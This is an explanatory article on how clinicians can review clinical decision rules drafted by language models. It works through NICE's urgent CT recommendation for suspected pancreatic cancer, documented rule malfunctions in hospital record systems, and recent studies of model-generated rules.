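# Human oversight of AI-generated decision rules in clinical software

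## What a clinical decision rule is and what its reviewer must decide

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, reminders or suggestions during care. It usually runs inside the electronic health record, where a surgery or hospital keeps patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. A doctor who prescribes warfarin to a pregnant patient may see a warning and the name of a safer drug. A nurse who opens the record of a patient with diabetes may see that a blood test is overdue. *Clinical Quality Language (CQL)*, a guide from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, repeats the field's usual standard for such software, the "five rights": the right information must reach the right people, in the right format, through the right channel, at the right time.

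Much clinical software consists of decision rules, which are if-then statements that a computer applies to a patient's record. Unlike the answers that a diagnostic model or chatbot produces for each case, a rule is complete before it is used on any patient, so a person can inspect it and reject it in advance. Language models can now draft these rules from a guideline or a plain-language request, and the reviewer who must approve them is often a doctor, nurse or pharmacist who cannot program and did not write them. How useful that approval is depends on which mistakes the reviewer can find.

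### One rule, taken apart

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes guidelines for clinicians in England and Wales. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated April 2026) covers the symptoms that should make a doctor think of cancer. Its recommendation 1.2.5, called "the CT rule" here, is an example of a clinical decision rule. It advises GPs to "consider an urgent, direct access CT scan", or an urgent ultrasound if CT is unavailable, "to assess for pancreatic cancer in people aged 60 and over" who have lost weight and have at least one of the following: diarrhoea, back pain, abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, constipation or new-onset diabetes.

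Several of these words have fixed meanings. "Urgent" means within two weeks. "Direct access" means the GP's practice keeps responsibility for the patient throughout, including for acting on the result. "Consider" is a weaker recommendation than "offer" or "refer". NICE uses "refer", for example, for people aged 40 and over with jaundice.

As a plain if-then statement, the recommendation might become:

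> WHEN a GP adds a symptom or diagnosis to the record,
> IF the patient is 60 or older, AND has weight loss, AND has at least one of the seven other features,
> THEN suggest that the GP consider an urgent direct access CT scan, or an ultrasound scan if CT is not available.

A clinical decision rule follows the pattern "ON event IF condition THEN action", as given in *Rules* by SNOMED International, which maintains a large vocabulary of clinical codes called SNOMED CT. The event triggers the rule. The rule then checks the condition against the patient's record using value sets. Each value set is a list of codes that represents one clinical idea.

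| Part | What it settles | In the CT rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Which event makes the rule run | A GP adds a symptom or diagnosis |
| Condition | Which test the computer applies to the record | Age 60 or over, weight loss, and at least one of seven features |
| Value sets | Which codes count as each clinical idea | Eight lists: one for weight loss and one for each of the seven features |
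| Action | What the clinician then sees or can do | A suggestion to consider an urgent CT scan, or ultrasound |

Nothing in the guideline corresponds to the WHEN line. NICE wrote for a doctor who already has the patient in the room, so whoever builds the rule has to choose when it runs. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes a GP system with four triggers: opening a record, adding a laboratory result, changing a medicine and updating the list of diagnoses. The builder also has some choice over the action. The CT rule could display only a line of text, or it could add a button that orders the scan. *A Description and Functional Taxonomy of Rule-based Decision Support Content* (Wright, Goldberg and colleagues, 2007) classifies the rules of a large hospital network by trigger, input data, intervention and the choices offered to the clinician.

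HL7's *Author's Guide*, from the organisation behind the main standards for exchanging health data, explains how to write a condition in Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a standard language for clinical logic that software can run. In CQL the CT rule's condition looks roughly like this:

```
valueset "Weight Loss": 'https://example.org/valueset/weight-loss'
valueset "Diarrhoea": 'https://example.org/valueset/diarrhoea'
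// ...and one such line for each of the other six features

context Patient

define "Has Another Feature":
  exists ([Condition: "Diarrhoea"])
    or exists ([Condition: "Back Pain"])
    or exists ([Condition: "Abdominal Pain"])
    or exists ([Condition: "Nausea"])
    or exists ([Condition: "Vomiting"])
    or exists ([Condition: "Constipation"])
    or exists ([Condition: "New-Onset Diabetes"])

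define "Consider Urgent CT":
  AgeInYears() >= 60
    and exists ([Condition: "Weight Loss"])
    and "Has Another Feature"
```

`AgeInYears()` calculates the patient's age today. Each `exists` checks whether the record has at least one entry whose code is in the named value set. The `and` operators require the patient to meet the age and weight loss conditions and have at least one of the seven features joined by `or`.

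A clinician could follow all of that with a little help and still miss ways the rule could go wrong. The rule's author chooses the labels in double quotation marks. CQL does not require a label to match the official name of the value set it refers to, though HL7 advises authors to keep the two the same. If "Weight Loss" referred to the codes for obesity, the last four lines would read the same. The rule also contains no dates, so a bout of diarrhoea in 1998 would count. Diabetes diagnosed thirty years ago would count too if the value set held the ordinary diabetes codes, because "new-onset" appears only in the label.

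The CQL contains neither the trigger nor the action. Both belong in a surrounding document, which has its own HL7 format with one element for when an action should happen and another for whether it should. A reviewer who approves the CQL alone has therefore approved only the condition.

### Who used to write the rules

In early systems, programmers wrote rules directly into the record software, and a revised rule could take weeks or months to reach clinicians. Arden Syntax, an older standard that HL7 now maintains, keeps each rule in its own file, called a "medical logic module". The working part of a module has slots named data, evoke (the trigger), logic and action, according to *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval*. These slots correspond closely to the parts in the table above. The language resembles English, which SNOMED International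 considers an advantage because clinicians can more easily check a module's clinical accuracy.

Many people who wrote rules never saw code. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (Zhou, Karipineni and colleagues, 2012) examined ten rule-writing tools at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. One held about 2,800 rules on interactions between pairs of drugs. Another, for reminders, had a screen with six tabs, where the rule's author selected the patients at risk, defined when a test was overdue and wrote the message for the doctor. "Knowledge engineers", usually nurses, pharmacists or physicians by training, filled in these screens and liaised between medical specialists and software engineers.

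Turning a guideline into a running rule takes a lot of work. A table in *Data in Diabetic Foot Care* lists four stages, each with a different author: guideline developers write the narrative text, clinical experts organise it into recommendations that software could carry out, knowledge engineers add codes and logic, and implementers fit the result to one site. Scott, McCay and Rowark (2023), in *2023 MCBK global meeting*, report on NICE's own attempt to do part of this work. People from NICE, industry, universities and healthcare providers held two in-person workshops, with fortnightly calls in between, to model one section of one guideline, on drug treatment for type 2 diabetes. When that phase ended in March 2023, they still had to demonstrate the model's use in the real world.

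A language model can compress most of these stages into a short automated run, which saves labour. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used one to turn NICE's cancer guidelines into executable rules, including the CT rule, and concluded that expert review has to remain part of any safe deployment. A knowledge engineer who wrote the CT rule by hand had to decide what counted as weight loss and how recent "new-onset" was, probably asked a specialist, and could explain the choice a year later. A model's draft also fixes these definitions, but the finished code may not show that there was a choice to make. The reviewer therefore has to do some of the thinking that the engineer used to do while writing the rule, because otherwise nobody will.

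### Four questions for the reviewer

To approve the CT rule, a reviewer must decide whether the guideline is right, whether the rule matches the guideline, whether the rule's codes match how local staff keep records, and whether the suggestion will help in practice. A clinician who cannot program is well placed to answer only some of these questions.

Whether the guideline is right is a medical question that can be answered without code, but it is still worth asking, because a rule can reproduce a guideline perfectly and be wrong. In January 2026, NICE removed an incorrect recommendation on blood tests for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Guidelines also go out of date. Until May 2025, NICE advised an urgent endoscopy for a 55-year-old with weight loss and reflux. It has since advised a suspected cancer referral, so a rule drafted from an old copy would recommend the wrong next step.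 The CT rule's age threshold of 60 is also debatable. The charity Pancreatic Cancer Action called it far too high and asked for 45, and NICE lists age thresholds, and the accuracy of primary care tests for suspected pancreatic cancer, among its research priorities. A reviewer can approve the rule without settling that debate, but should know which edition of the guideline it came from and whether local specialists accept it.

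Fidelity is how exactly a rule matches its source, and a clinician's chance of judging it correctly depends on how the rule is presented. In this example, the reviewer can quickly check that the rule includes patients aged exactly 60, requires weight loss, accepts any one of the seven features, uses "consider" rather than "refer", and gives ultrasound as the fallback. Anyone who understands the guideline can do this if they have a trustworthy English version of the code and the full source text. Gupta and colleagues print a sample of what their reviewers saw, which shows this same recommendation in a shortened wording without the ultrasound option, so a rule that omitted ultrasound would match it perfectly.

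Gaps in the guideline are harder to deal with than slips in the rule. Recommendation 1.2.5 gives no figure for weight loss. NICE has separate advice on unexplained weight loss that points to no particular cancer, and the evidence for that advice concerned a mean loss of more than 5% of body weight within six months. If a drafter borrowed that figure, the CT rule would be more precise but less faithful to the guideline, and it would miss a patient who had lost 4%. If the drafter left the figure out, whoever enters the code would have to decide how much weight loss counts. Either choice is defensible, but it is a clinical choice, and the reviewer can make it only if someone points it out. *Development of computable guidelines*, a checklist for guideline groups, recommends that specialists in health data build and test the value sets and logic while the group is still drafting the text, partly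 because this can make the text clearer.

A reviewer cannot tell just by reading a rule whether its codes match the local record. A GP may type "has lost a stone since Christmas" as free text, or enter two weights six months apart, and never pick a code for weight loss. The search then finds nothing and the rule does not fire for a patient it should flag, which is a missed alert. The section of the record that holds a code matters too. SNOMED International gives the example of a rule that displays guidance on stage 1 kidney disease whenever it finds the matching code, which produces a false alert when the code is under past history. In the CT rule, a search that ignored sections could count a mother's diabetes, entered under family history, as the patient's own.

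These details vary from place to place. According to *A Mobile Clinical Decision Support Tool*, the executable form of a rule often contains codes, service details and screen quirks specific to one site, which makes it hard to share. MITRE advises checking CQL against representative data from every site that will use it. A clinician can contribute knowledge of how colleagues really record things, which an analyst may lack. But the answer has to come from the expanded code lists and a search of real records, and most clinicians will need an analyst for that.

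A rule can do well on all of this and still be a nuisance when it overlaps with other rules. A 62-year-old with unexplained weight loss and upper abdominal pain fits the CT rule, but also fits NICE's advice to refer for suspected oesophageal or stomach cancer and its advice to offer a stool test for bowel cancer. NICE prints these overlapping actions together and leaves the decision to the GP's clinical judgement, whereas three independent rules would produce three alerts.

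The CT rule above would also fire for someone who had a scan last week. HL7's worked example, a reminder about chlamydia screening, has extra lines that suppress it if the patient has a result from the past year, if a test is already on order, or if the record holds a reason for not testing. NICE's recommendation has no such exceptions, presumably because GPs don't need to be told them. In software they have to be written out, and a draft that follows the guideline closely will omit them.

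Clinicians can judge whether a rule's suggestion is well timed and practical without reading any code, and probably better than the programmers can. They know at what point in a ten-minute appointment a suggestion about a scan would be welcome, and whether the local hospital could do the scan within two weeks. But they cannot tell from experience how many alerts the rule will produce. *Putting Meaning into Meaningful Use* argues that a trigger has to be accurate and ideally infrequent to change what clinicians do. Back pain and constipation are common at 60, and a practice can find out how often they appear in the same record as a code for weight loss only by running the rule on its own data.

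## How clinical rules go wrong

Hospitals used clinical rules for decades before language models could draft any. Trained people wrote those rules and usually tested them, but the rules still failed fairly often. Researchers call it a malfunction when a rule does not work as its designers intended or expected. The record of such malfunctions is the baseline for judging model-drafted rules. The most closely studied ones happened at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced four of them through firing logs, source code and, in one case, old backup tapes.

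### Four failures in Boston

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, commonly leaves the thyroid underactive. The Brigham had a rule that suggested a thyroid blood test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code in the record system changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, so it kept checking for the old code.

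Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the rule still fired for them and missed only those who started the drug after the change. Because the rule fired only after a patient had taken the drug for a year, no alert could be missed until late 2010. The daily number of alerts then fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started. In February 2013, one of the researchers used this rule as an example while demonstrating the record system and found that it did not fire for test patients who plainly qualified. Staff fixed it the next day. The team estimated from the rule's normal firing rate that 9,774 alerts had failed to fire, though one patient can account for several.

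After this discovery, the team plotted the daily firings of all 201 active alerts. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011, while the matching reminders for other ages continued. The hand-kept change log listed no edits since 2006, but backup tapes showed that someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status without entering a value for either to match. The software treated an empty condition as false, so the rule could never fire, and about 177,000 alerts failed to appear over 850 days. Wright and colleagues suspected that an engineer had edited the wrong rule, in which case testing would have covered only the rule the engineer meant to change. Any nurse who read the altered rule would have questioned a smoking condition for two-year-olds, but nobody had a reason to reread a rule that had been in use for years.

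The other two failures produced too many alerts. In one, programmers tidied some code during a software upgrade in a way that should have changed nothing, but reminders appeared for the wrong patients. A healthy two-month-old boy's record filled up with suggestions for mammograms and cervical smears. Across the system, about 859,000 surplus alerts fired before staff corrected the fault a few days later. In the other, a separate service that sorted drugs into classes failed to restart properly and stopped identifying any drug as an antiplatelet (a drug, such as aspirin, that makes clots less likely). A rule that recommended antiplatelets for heart patients then fired for those already taking them, producing roughly 70,000 surplus alerts in 19 days.

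### How common malfunctions are, and what causes them

The Brigham had built its own record system, so its problems might have been unique to it. To find out, the team surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who answered, 27 had seen at least one malfunction and 11 saw four or more a year. Eighteen were "not very" or "not at all" confident that their procedures would stop every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence that malfunctions happen elsewhere than of how common they are.

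Many of the same researchers then collected cases more widely. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, analysed 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites, most of which used commercial record systems. They classified each malfunction by its cause, how people discovered it, when it began, and how it affected the rule's firing. They sorted the causes as follows.

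| Cause | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build error (sound design, wrongly entered) | 14 | An analyst types 10 instead of 16 as the lowest age for chlamydia screening |
| Conceptualization error (faulty design) | 11 | A specialist listing heparins, a family of blood thinners, leaves out the low-molecular-weight ones |
| New code, concept or term | 10 | A new form of an epilepsy drug enters the drug list but not the rule |
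| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambles diagnosis codes |
| Move between computer environments | 7 | An unfinished rule goes live along with a finished batch |
| New value | 6 | The system starts to store weight in kilograms instead of pounds |
| Failure of an external service | 4 | A drug classification service stops working after maintenance |
| Message does not match logic | 3 | The message cites the list of diagnoses, but the rule also reads past visits |
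| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 | Nobody switches on the flu vaccine reminder for the season |
| Change to a shared component | 1 | Someone corrects a value set for one rule and breaks another |

Build and conceptualization errors lead the list, and they were also the main causes of the eight malfunctions of a blood pressure alert described in *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial*. A reviewer who compares a rule with its written specification will find a build error but not a conceptualization error, because a conceptualization error is also in the specification.

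Thirty-seven of the 68 rules were faulty when they went live, and the other 31 worked at first and broke later. Users reported 37 of the malfunctions, and reviews of firing records revealed 17. Testing found only five, but this count understates how many faults testing catches because the researchers left out most of those that staff had caught before release.

It is much less clear how much these malfunctions harm patients. A 2024 scoping review collected 130 malfunctions from 28 articles, but the articles described a possible effect on care for only 29 of them (22%). The Brigham figures are also counts of alerts, not injuries. The review found no malfunctions in standards-based decision support, which includes CQL. This is probably because little had been published about such systems by April 2022, when the reviewers ran their search, and it is no reason to think the systems are safer.

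### Why nobody reports a missing alert

In 33 of the 68 cases, a rule fired when it should not have, and in 18 a rule failed to fire when it should have. The true share of missed alerts is probably higher, because users report most malfunctions and can report only what they see on their screens. At the Brigham, users complained almost immediately about both malfunctions that produced large numbers of unneeded alerts. The thyroid and lead failures lasted for years, and neither was discovered through a user report.

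The person who receives a false alert can see that it is wrong, but a missing alert is harder to notice. A doctor would have to remember both that the patient needs the test and that the software should have mentioned it, and a doctor who remembers the test has little need for the alert. Even a total failure can go without complaint. At one hospital in the 68-case collection, advice on whether a scan was appropriate normally appeared more than 1,000 times a day. When a connection failed, the advice disappeared for four days and nobody complained, but automated monitoring detected the problem.

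Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, searched five years of records of when 226 rules fired at a hospital in Oregon. They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which the hospital's analysts or users had noticed. One was in a reminder to give the flu vaccine before discharge, which staff had to switch on by hand each autumn and forgot to in two seasons. Another was in a rule that checked whether a blood cancer clinic had recorded patients' heights, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses. That rule stopped working when the clinic's entry in the system was retired. Nine other odd patterns remained unexplained, so there may have been more than four malfunctions.

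When no alert appears, a clinician often cannot tell whether a rule failed or never existed. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, one respondent described two lumbar punctures that went ahead because no alert had warned about anticoagulants, which make bleeding around the spine more likely. The respondent did not say whether the hospital had a rule for this.

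### Lists that are too broad and brackets in the wrong place

Some faults are so small that a careful reader can miss them. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving how a patient takes a drug. In one organisation, a rule suggested treatment for smokers who were not yet receiving any. Its value set listed drugs by ingredient, including varenicline, which people take as tablets to help them stop smoking. In 2021 American regulators approved varenicline as a nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray was automatically added to the value set, so the rule treated smokers who used it as already receiving treatment, and the alert stopped appearing for them. One of the researchers found the fault by checking the rule after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

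A value set that is too broad can cause missed alerts or false ones, depending on its place in the rule. The varenicline list identified patients to exclude, so an extra drug on it led to missed alerts. At several organisations, eye drops for glaucoma likewise counted as a heart drug and suppressed a reminder to prescribe a real one. Transplant patients who swallow ciclosporin need regular blood tests, but a list of people to be monitored also included people who used it as eye drops, which caused false alerts. Doctors dismissed these with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" In the CT rule, every value set helps to select patients, so a list that is too broad would cause false alerts and one that is too narrow would cause missed ones.

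A punctuation error in a rule can do as much damage as a wrong list. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* (Marcolino, Rezende and colleagues, 2026) describes Brazilian software that advises on the blood thinner warfarin through 210 messages, 133 of them about interactions with other drugs. Before pharmacists used the advice, a physician, a pharmacist, a dentist and two medical students entered invented patients and checked whether the right message appeared. Most of the errors they found were misplaced parentheses, misplaced connectors (the ANDs and ORs that join conditions) and spelling mistakes. One sample rule printed in the paper still has an unclosed parenthesis, though that may be a typesetting error.

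The CT rule shows why parentheses matter. Suppose someone wrote its condition on one line, as "60 or over AND weight loss AND diarrhoea OR back pain", and so on through the seven features. Most programming languages group the ANDs first, so the rule would fire for a 25-year-old with only back pain. A clinician who read the line aloud would probably understand it as NICE intended and approve it.

### When a blank counts as "no"

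Clinicians usually record what they find but seldom what they looked for and did not find. A missing code can therefore mean that the patient does not have the condition or that nobody checked. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* calls an absence based on little information a "weak no" and one based on good information a "strong no". A rule that checks only for the code treats both kinds of absence the same way.

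Patient records often omit conditions that patients have. A table in *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* includes a Dutch study of 816 patients. Among those whom a diagnostic interview identified as anxious, only 16.5% had any sign of anxiety in their GP records, even in free text or prescriptions. Records also omit physical illnesses. In interviews reported in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, clinicians said they had stopped updating patients' lists of diagnoses because the lists were already so incomplete. The trial's researchers had earlier written algorithms to find missing diagnoses, for instance by inferring diabetes from a high blood sugar result and a prescription for metformin.

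CQL can represent missing information. HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Specification* describes a logic with three values: true, false and unknown. But the `exists` test, on which the whole CT rule depends, never returns unknown. Since a 2017 revision by HL7, it has returned false even when the list it examines is missing. Comparisons can cause a different problem, which a reader of the *Author's Guide* pointed out in a change request that HL7 accepted. If one search keeps only entries that lasted at least 120 days and another keeps only those that lasted less, an entry of unknown length appears in neither result. Similarly, a pair of rules for good and poor kidney function could both miss every patient whose kidney function hadn't been tested.

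Missing data can stop a rule from firing, as uncoded weight loss does in the CT rule, but it can also make a rule fire wrongly. A rule that fires unless the patient has already had a test will fire for someone who had the test at another hospital. The dangerous case is a rule that suggests penicillin when the record lists no penicillin allergy, because it treats the missing entry as evidence that the drug is safe. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of 69 articles, recommends that clinicians record the absence of allergies explicitly. A rule could then look for that entry and prompt the doctor to check if it is missing. Whether the prompt is worth the interruption is a clinical decision, but the code will include or omit it even if nobody has considered the question.

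### Which faults a reviewer could have caught

Some of these faults are visible in the rule's text, such as a wrong age limit, a misplaced bracket, a forgotten exclusion, or a message that does not fit the logic. In the 68-case collection, build errors, conceptualization errors and mismatched messages add up to 28. That is a generous estimate of what a reviewer could have found by reading, because some were hard to see. One rule, meant for patients who inhaled the steroid fluticasone, also fired for people who used it as a nasal spray. Nothing in its text was wrong, so a reviewer would have had to think of the spray and notice that it was not excluded.

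Other faults show only when someone compares the rule with local data. Someone who reads only the rule's text cannot tell that the laboratory sometimes enters "specimen hemolyzed" (a spoiled blood sample) where the rule needs a number, or that the live system differs from the test system.

The remaining faults arise after the reviewer signs. They include the faults in the 31 rules that worked at first and failed later, which would have occurred whether a person or a model had drafted the rules. Rules can fail because drug codes change, software is upgraded or clinics close. They can also fail when a hospital changes its practices and the software stays the same. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examines an alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, that warned staff when a patient's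 isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. In April 2023, at about the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear a mask, staff suddenly began to dismiss the alert far more often. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it.

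## How language models write clinical rules and where they err

People wrote all the faulty rules described so far, but a language model can make the same kinds of mistake. Which ones it makes depends partly on how much of the work it does in a single pass. In the simplest method, one-step generation, someone gives the model a guideline or a request and asks for finished code. For the CT rule, the model would receive recommendation 1.2.5 and return something like the CQL shown earlier, and the reviewer would see only that code.

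### From guideline text to code

Staged generation splits rule writing into steps so that people can inspect the output of each. Gupta and colleagues had a model go through NICE's cancer guidelines in three passes. In the first, it listed the clinical terms and sorted them into categories such as symptoms and imaging. In the second, it defined the relations that could apply to those terms, such as *have* (a symptom) or *offer* (a scan). In the third, it wrote rules from those terms and relations. For the CT rule, the first pass would produce terms such as "weight loss", "back pain" and "CT", the second would produce relations for having a symptom and considering a scan, and the third would combine these with the age limit in a rule.

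A clinician can check the list of terms without knowing any code, and an invented term is less likely to end up in the finished rule. But anything left out at an early stage will also be missing from that rule. If the relation for recommending a scan has a slot for the type of scan but none for its urgency, the rule can't include "urgent". Staging also doesn't guarantee better rules. On the lung cancer guideline, Gupta and colleagues' staged method did no better than one-step generation, though it left fewer recommendations untranslated.

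Another method is to have the model draw a decision tree and then turn it into code. Each branching point is one question, such as whether the patient is 65 or older, and each path ends in a recommendation. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a large open collection of guidelines. The researchers first kept only documents from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American public health agency, and from PubMed, an index of medical papers. A model recorded each document's disease or drug, age group, race, gender and date. When documents matched on everything but the date, the researchers kept only the newest. A guideline on diagnosing a disease could match one on treating it, so this filter may have removed some advice that was still current.

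The pipeline then cut each document into passages that contained whole recommendations. From each passage, a model extracted the patients concerned, the clinical condition, the recommended action, any exceptions and the grade of evidence. The researchers discarded near-duplicates and anything that named no concrete action or didn't fit an if-then form. A model converted each remaining recommendation into a decision tree, and a validator model checked that every condition was clear, every branch led to an output and the guideline supported every variable. The pipeline then converted the tree into a Python function. Final checks confirmed that the function ran on sample inputs and agreed with the tree.

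These checks should catch a branch that leads nowhere, but they are less likely to catch a wrong number. If the guideline's age cutoff were 60 and the tree used 70, the tree would still be complete and clear, and age would still be a variable the guideline supports. The final check would also miss the error, because it compares the code with the tree, not with the guideline.

Shen and colleagues use these functions to train another language model rather than running them on real patients. A program invents patients, runs the function on each and records the output as the right answer. A function with a wrong threshold would therefore teach the model wrong answers. The training raised a nine-billion-parameter model's average score on four medical tests from 53.3% to 58.8%, so the functions were useful overall, but we can't tell from that result how many of them matched their guidelines.

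Commercial tools have begun to include AI drafting of clinical rules. FHIR IQ's *Getting Started* describes a product for writing quality measures in Clinical Quality Language (CQL). The user enters the purpose, the patients and the clinical criteria, generates code with AI or a visual builder, checks it, tests it on sample patients and exports it. The guide shows that such tools are available, but it doesn't establish whether any hospital runs the rules they produce.

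### Triage rules with no guideline to copy

Sometimes no guideline exists yet, as in the early months of COVID-19, and the model has to draft rules from a request alone. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, tested this by comparing models' rules with 41 that senior emergency, trauma and infectious disease doctors had already written for monitoring COVID-19 patients. The patients sent in their symptoms and vital signs several times a day, and the doctors' rules marked each report red for high risk, green for low risk, "uncertain" if data were missing, and amber otherwise. Two hospitals had used the system. The researchers ran the models' rules on data from 109 of its patients, which had produced 3,277 triage results, and counted how often the models' rules agreed with the doctors'.

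GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote poor rules when the request was vague. Asked only for COVID-19 monitoring rules, they covered matters such as mask wearing and curfew violations. Adding a worked example about banking fraud detection moved the drafts closer to triage, but only 6 of 20 attempts used variables comparable to those in the hospitals' system. Those six agreed with the clinicians' rules between 1.7% and 26.4% of the time.

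The researchers then named the variables in the request and added newer models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They tried six prompt styles, ten times each.

| Measure | Other models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Reasoning models (o1-mini, Grok-4, Claude 4 Sonnet) | Clinicians' rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average agreement with the clinicians' rules, lowest to highest | 31.6% to 70.7% | 36.3% to 81.7% | |
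| Number of rules | 2 to 25 | 3 to 94 | 41 |
| Complexity score (decision points such as IF, AND and OR) | 4 to 71 | 4 to 183 | 44 |

Grok-4 produced the best average score when the researchers asked first for a clinical protocol, then for daily monitoring rules, and then for code. But Gemini got one of its lower scores with the same sequence, so the approach does not work well for every model.

For a reviewer, the variation between repeated attempts matters more than the average. With one style of prompt, agreement ranged from 2.3% to 85.3% across ten attempts by Claude 4 Sonnet. One good draft is therefore little reason to trust another from the same model and the same request, and each draft needs its own review.

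Sivasothy and colleagues call the number of rules "interpretability", but a set of 94 rules is no easier to understand than a set of 41. Their agreement score also gives the same weight to a red patient marked green, which could be dangerous, and a green patient marked amber, which mostly takes up a nurse's time. Some disagreements were about local conventions. The clinicians' system started every patient at amber, whereas some drafts started at "uncertain", and the researchers suggest stating the default in the request. The drafts also contained logic errors. Some never marked incomplete data as uncertain, and some replaced a correct amber with red. All of these models are now old, so 81.7% is a poor guide to what a model could do in late 2026.

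### Drafted by models, run by a fixed program

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDEx, a system for planning treatment from guidelines. Two newer models, the coding assistants GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote its rules from published guidelines and decision trees. The researchers checked the structure of the code, tested it on examples based on the guidelines, reviewed it themselves and then froze it. For each patient, a smaller language model extracts the facts needed for the rules from the patient's record, an ordinary program applies the rules, and the smaller model writes up the result.

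The researchers had to check lung cancer rules that sort patients into nine treatment scenarios, which the program tries in a fixed order. Metastatic cancer with a treatable mutation comes first, and the last line assigns every remaining patient without metastases to "resectable", meaning that surgeons could remove the tumour. Each line is easy to read, but its effect depends on all the lines above it. A clinician who approved the last line by itself would be approving a rule that classifies every patient without metastases as resectable.

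Lu and colleagues compared this arrangement with methods in which the language model also applied the guideline, including some in which several copies of the model conferred. All the methods used the same guideline content. The base models, which read the records and wrote the answers, were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Base model | Fixed program applies the guideline | Best method in which the model applies it |
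| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEGA-CDP: agreement with the correct conclusion | Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 83.7% |
| MEGA-CDP: agreement with the correct conclusion | Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| MedGUIDE: correct multiple-choice answer | Qwen3-8B | 69.7% | 69.4% |
| MedGUIDE: correct multiple-choice answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 68.9% |

The gap nearly vanishes on MedGUIDE because the rules often leave several acceptable options, and the language model then has to choose among them.

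A third test used 1,000 real lung cancer cases and added another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one comparison, the program and the language model received identical patient facts and had to pick one of the nine scenarios. The program's choice matched the clinician's plan in 79.9% of cases. The language model's best result was 59.5%, when its prompt quoted the guideline's entry rules word for word. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help on this measure. On a looser score that accepted any scenario from the right group, the model with step-by-step reasoning matched the program at 94.2%. This suggests that the small model usually found the right area of the guideline but made mistakes on the finer distinctions.

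I would not apply these results to large models, because the base models have seven or eight billion parameters and the models that drafted the rules are far more capable. The tests don't show that GPT-6-Astra would misapply a guideline that it can translate into code.

A fixed program's accuracy also depends on the facts it receives. When the researchers replaced the structured facts with a free-text summary and let the model estimate the cancer's stage, the unchanged rules picked the right scenario in 24.7% of cases, down from 67.0%.

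Lu and colleagues don't report how many mistakes they found in the assistants' drafts, the figure a future reviewer would most want. They also say their own checks don't replace independent clinical validation. An older study, *CMQCIC-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough idea of what expert checking might add. It used rules for 76 hospital quality indicators in China. Across 20 models, average accuracy was 77.7% with rules that GPT-4o had broken into steps and experts had reviewed, and 71.3% when each model broke down the rules itself. Some of that gap probably comes from GPT-4o's ability rather than the expert review, since many of the 20 models were much weaker.

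### Guidelines that a model interprets afresh

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) also used a model to turn guidelines into decision trees, which people checked. GPT-4o, rather than a fixed program, then applies the tree to each patient. It reads the patient's notes and answers a yes-or-no question at each branching point, such as whether the patient has a "thunderclap" headache (a sudden, extremely severe one). Where a diagnosis needs, say, two of three features, the system uses a separate question for each feature and counts the answers.

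The researchers ran the system five times on 323 invented patients with headache, back pain or possible prostate cancer. It missed nobody who needed a referral. It was much worse at choosing the right referral or treatment, scoring 0.44 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer, where 1 is perfect. It also referred too many people. Only 82% of the headache patients it referred needed it, or about 21 unnecessary referrals among the 30 patients who should have had none. Phrases such as "denies neurological deficits" often caused these errors. The system did better on prostate cancer because the guideline relies mostly on blood test results, which leave less to interpret.

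A reviewer could approve one of these trees and still not know what the system would do, because its output also depends on how GPT-4o reads each note. That reading can change with another clinician's phrasing, a new model version or a second run. A frozen rule always gives the same result for the same coded facts, so one approval covers every patient whose facts are recorded correctly. The approval lasts until someone changes the rule or, as with amiodarone at the Brigham, something the rule relies on. For a system like CPGPrompt, a reviewer can approve the tree once, but the model's interpretation of real notes needs continual checking.

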